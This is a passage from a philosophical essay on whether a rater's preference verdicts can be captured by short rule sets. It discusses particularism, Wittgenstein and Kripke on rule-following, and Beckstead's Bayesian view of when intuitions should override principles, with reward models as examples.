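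Rules can still exist when a feature counts for a verdict in one case and against it in another. The drug example follows a simple rule, which is to trust the colour you see unless you have taken the drug, and then to reverse it. To rule out every rule, a particularist would have to show that the list of such conditions never ends. The list does end for any rater who responds in a fixed way to a limited set of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a table giving the verdict for each is a complete set of rules, though it has many more entries than the few principles Rawls wanted.

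The claim that no short rules exist is much harder to dismiss. There are 2^1,024 ways to fill in that table. Thirty rules as compact as "Is this hate speech?" would take roughly 750 bits, and texts of that length can describe at most 2^750 of the possible tables. So for nearly every possible rater of this kind, no short set of rules matches all its verdicts. But real raters' tables are not filled in at random, so the count shows only that we can't assume short rules exist for them.

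Particularists can also accept that a rule set matches every verdict. If "killing is wrong" fails in a case of self-defence, a defender of principles can add an exception and get the right answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists deny that the amended principle determines the verdict, even when it agrees with the features of the case. This claim is about what makes a verdict right, so measuring a rule set's fidelity cannot test it. Dancy still allows, in a 1993 book quoted by *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006), that a principle can be a "reminder" of the importance a property can have. A short list of rules could help a new rater in this way, even if its verdicts were often wrong.

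### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, agree that a verdict can reverse as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to thinking it was wrong. But they hold that the actions we call right have something in common besides our calling them right.

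*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) reconstructs an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People learn a word such as "game" or "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases fairly consistently. The best explanation, they argue, is that the examples share a pattern that the learner has picked up. They add that moral words apply because of how things are, which is why we ask someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide to point to a relevant difference between the two.

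This is a good argument against the claim that no rules exist, but not against the claim that no short rules exist. The shared pattern may be a long series of alternatives, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept that it may be enormously complex. Tsu discusses Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern people with limited minds can learn ought to be short and clear. If so, it is odd that nobody has stated it, even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that people can learn a pattern without being able to state it, but Tsu thinks they would then have to explain how.

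Reward models suggest that a machine can learn a regularity that its developers have not stated. On all five of Movva and colleagues' datasets, the reward model predicted choices better than the features the researchers could extract. With a better search, researchers might still be able to put that regularity into words.

Learning a pattern from a few examples also doesn't show that the pattern is short, because learners start with prior knowledge, as the model given the prompt "Is this hate speech?" did. McDowell similarly argues that teaching a pupil with a few cases refines a sense of what resembles what, which the pupil already has from being human and sharing a way of life with the teacher. The pupil doesn't guess a formula from the cases. The rule can therefore be short for such a pupil and extremely long for anyone who needs it in neutral terms. Tsu gives the example of an elderly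 man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese onlooker would recognise as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see why they are acts of piety.

Tsu cites two other accounts that do not require a feature common to every case. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird more quickly than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. John Horty treats concepts as collections of defaults, such as "birds fly", which people drop when they learn that a particular bird is a penguin. Both accounts are a problem for Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but hardly for rule sets. An analyst can write "prefer the answer that is more like these three examples" or "normally prefer the more detailed answer, but not for a frightened patient",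 and test either rule on held-out pairs.

Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, unrelated to evaluation, can explain why no neutral description seems to capture everything an evaluative word covers. If he is right, a rule for what counts as polite is hard to write for much the same reasons as a rule for what counts as a game.

A rater's failure to state the rule is poor evidence that no one can state it. Most people in the moral-dilemma experiments could not state the principle about intended harm, though philosophers had stated it long before. Failed attempts by experts and language models are better evidence, but they show only that nobody has succeeded so far.

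### "Add 2"

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a problem that affects even the simplest rules. In an example that McDowell takes from him, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and can't see that he has made a mistake. What he wrote up to 1,000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" and endlessly many other rules. Saul Kripke's 1982 version concerns someone who has never added a number as large as 57. By "plus", this person might have meant an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so that 68 plus 57 is 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past could rule this out.

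An ordinary shortage of data is less serious, because well-chosen new pairs can make up for it, as they did with length and facts. A teacher can likewise rule out any particular odd rule by asking the pupil to go further. But after every such test, some rules still fit all the answers so far and diverge later. Assigning those rules a low prior probability is sensible in practice, but it doesn't establish what makes one rule the one the person meant, which is what Kripke's sceptic asks.

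Writing the rule down doesn't remove the difficulty, because the pupil already has the words "add 2" and applies them differently. If the teacher says "and do the same after 1,000", the pupil may have his own idea of what "the same" means. Too little data can leave us unsure which rule a rater follows, but here we have the rule's text and still don't know what it requires. "Prefer the more detailed answer" doesn't settle whether a table of figures counts as detail, or whether repeating a warning in three different wordings does. A definition of "detail" would settle these cases but leave others open.

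Disagreement between models that read the same rule is a milder problem, because an analyst can measure it and word the rule more clearly. An analyst can also implement the rule as a fixed program that, for example, counts the separate facts in each answer. For practical purposes, the program then determines every future verdict, and the analyst can test whether its counts match the rater's judgements of detail.

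McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people told to add 2 will write 1,002 after 1,000. He thinks this confidence rests on shared ways of responding, and that the idea of a mental mechanism set running by the rule is a myth. He uses this against those who demand a formula for kindness because they assume that judgements can't be consistent without one. If even "add 2" depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, the lack of a formula can't show that a judgement is arbitrary. When two raters disagree about whether an answer is condescending, one may run out of arguments and be able to say only "Don't you see?", but on McDowell's view that rater may still be right.

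This is a reasonable defence of judgement without formulas, but it doesn't show that preferences can't be put into rules, because it applies equally to arithmetic. People with the same schooling apply a rule as short as "add 2" with almost perfect agreement. If rules for preferences work less well, there must be some other reason.

### When a principle and a verdict conflict

McDowell holds that when a code gives a verdict that strikes a good judge as wrong, the code is at fault. Rawls allows a principle to overrule the judge's verdict in some cases. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that the person could not have changed even by choosing to. When shown the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits, many withdraw the blame and accept the rule. Rawls thinks it counts in a principle's favour that it can overrule a verdict in this way. He would also like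 to find what went wrong with the verdict, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, but he doesn't require this.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives a more general account of when to revise a moral theory and when to revise the intuitions that conflict with it. He treats intuitions as measurements that contain errors, and theories as curves fitted to those measurements. Theories can therefore overfit, as rule sets can. In his Bayesian approach, a theory's probability depends on its prior plausibility and on how well it predicts the intuitions. The more error we expect in the intuitions, the more the prior plausibility should count.

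Suppose someone thinks the rule "prefer the more detailed answer" is four times as likely to be correct as the same rule with an exception for frightened patients. A rater whose verdicts are right 80% of the time then picks the less detailed answer for a frightened patient. That verdict is four times as likely if the exception is correct as it is if the plain rule is correct (80% versus 20%), so the two rules are now equally likely. Two more such verdicts, if their errors are independent, make the exception 16 times as likely as the plain rule. If the rater were right only 60% of the time, the plain rule would still be slightly more likely after all three verdicts, at about 1.2 to 1.

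Errors that share a cause change this calculation. If the rater was tired and picked short answers all afternoon, the second and third verdicts add almost nothing to the first. Beckstead compares two compasses. One has random errors that average out, so enough readings will find north. The other varies around a single reading taken from the first compass, so averaging its readings never removes the error in that one reading. Many small variations on one counterexample may be no better than repeated readings of the second compass. Beckstead therefore gives more weight to counterexamples of different kinds. A frightened patient, a child asking about a death and a driver asking the way would together be stronger evidence against the rule about detail than three frightened patients.

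He gives three reasons to expect correlated errors of this kind. Whole societies have been confidently wrong about slavery and the treatment of women, experiments have found many biases in judgement, and some widely held moral convictions contradict one another. He thinks philosophers trust their intuitions too much when they drop an otherwise successful theory because of one or two striking cases.

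Beckstead considers intuitions about principles unreliable as well, so this doesn't favour principles in general. In his account, the advantage of simple theories comes from the prior belief that simpler theories are more likely to be true, for those who hold it. He acknowledges that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical of this belief in ethics. Anyone persuaded by McDowell would have no reason to share it either, since the existence of a simple code is what is in dispute.

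Beckstead also describes when a single counterexample should be enough to reject a principle. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. Derek Parfit imagined two hells. In Hell One, some people suffer greatly. Hell Two has the same suffering plus many more people who suffer slightly less. Average well-being is higher in Hell Two, so the theory ranks it as better, which is absurd. The case is so damaging because the theory's supporters didn't intend this result, they had been thinking of very different cases (choices between more people and happier people, all with good lives), and nearly everyone is confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse. The frightened woman's case is similar on a small scale. Whoever wrote "prefer the more detailed answer" was probably thinking of people who want information, and few would doubt which answer is kinder, so that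 judgement should override the rule.

These arguments are about which standard is correct. An analyst who wants to explain a rater's verdicts has less freedom to overrule them, because a biased choice is still the rater's choice. The analyst can discount a label that the rater wouldn't repeat, but not one that the rater would repeat, even if the analyst considers it mistaken. Rawls's test could help with labels that seem mistaken but that the rater would repeat, since the analyst can show the rater the principle and see whether the rater withdraws the verdict. A rater who withdraws it may have recognised a mistake, or may just be going along with a plausible suggestion, as people did when they defended photographs they had turned down. Asking the rater to judge new pairs some weeks later, without mentioning the principle, would help to tell which.
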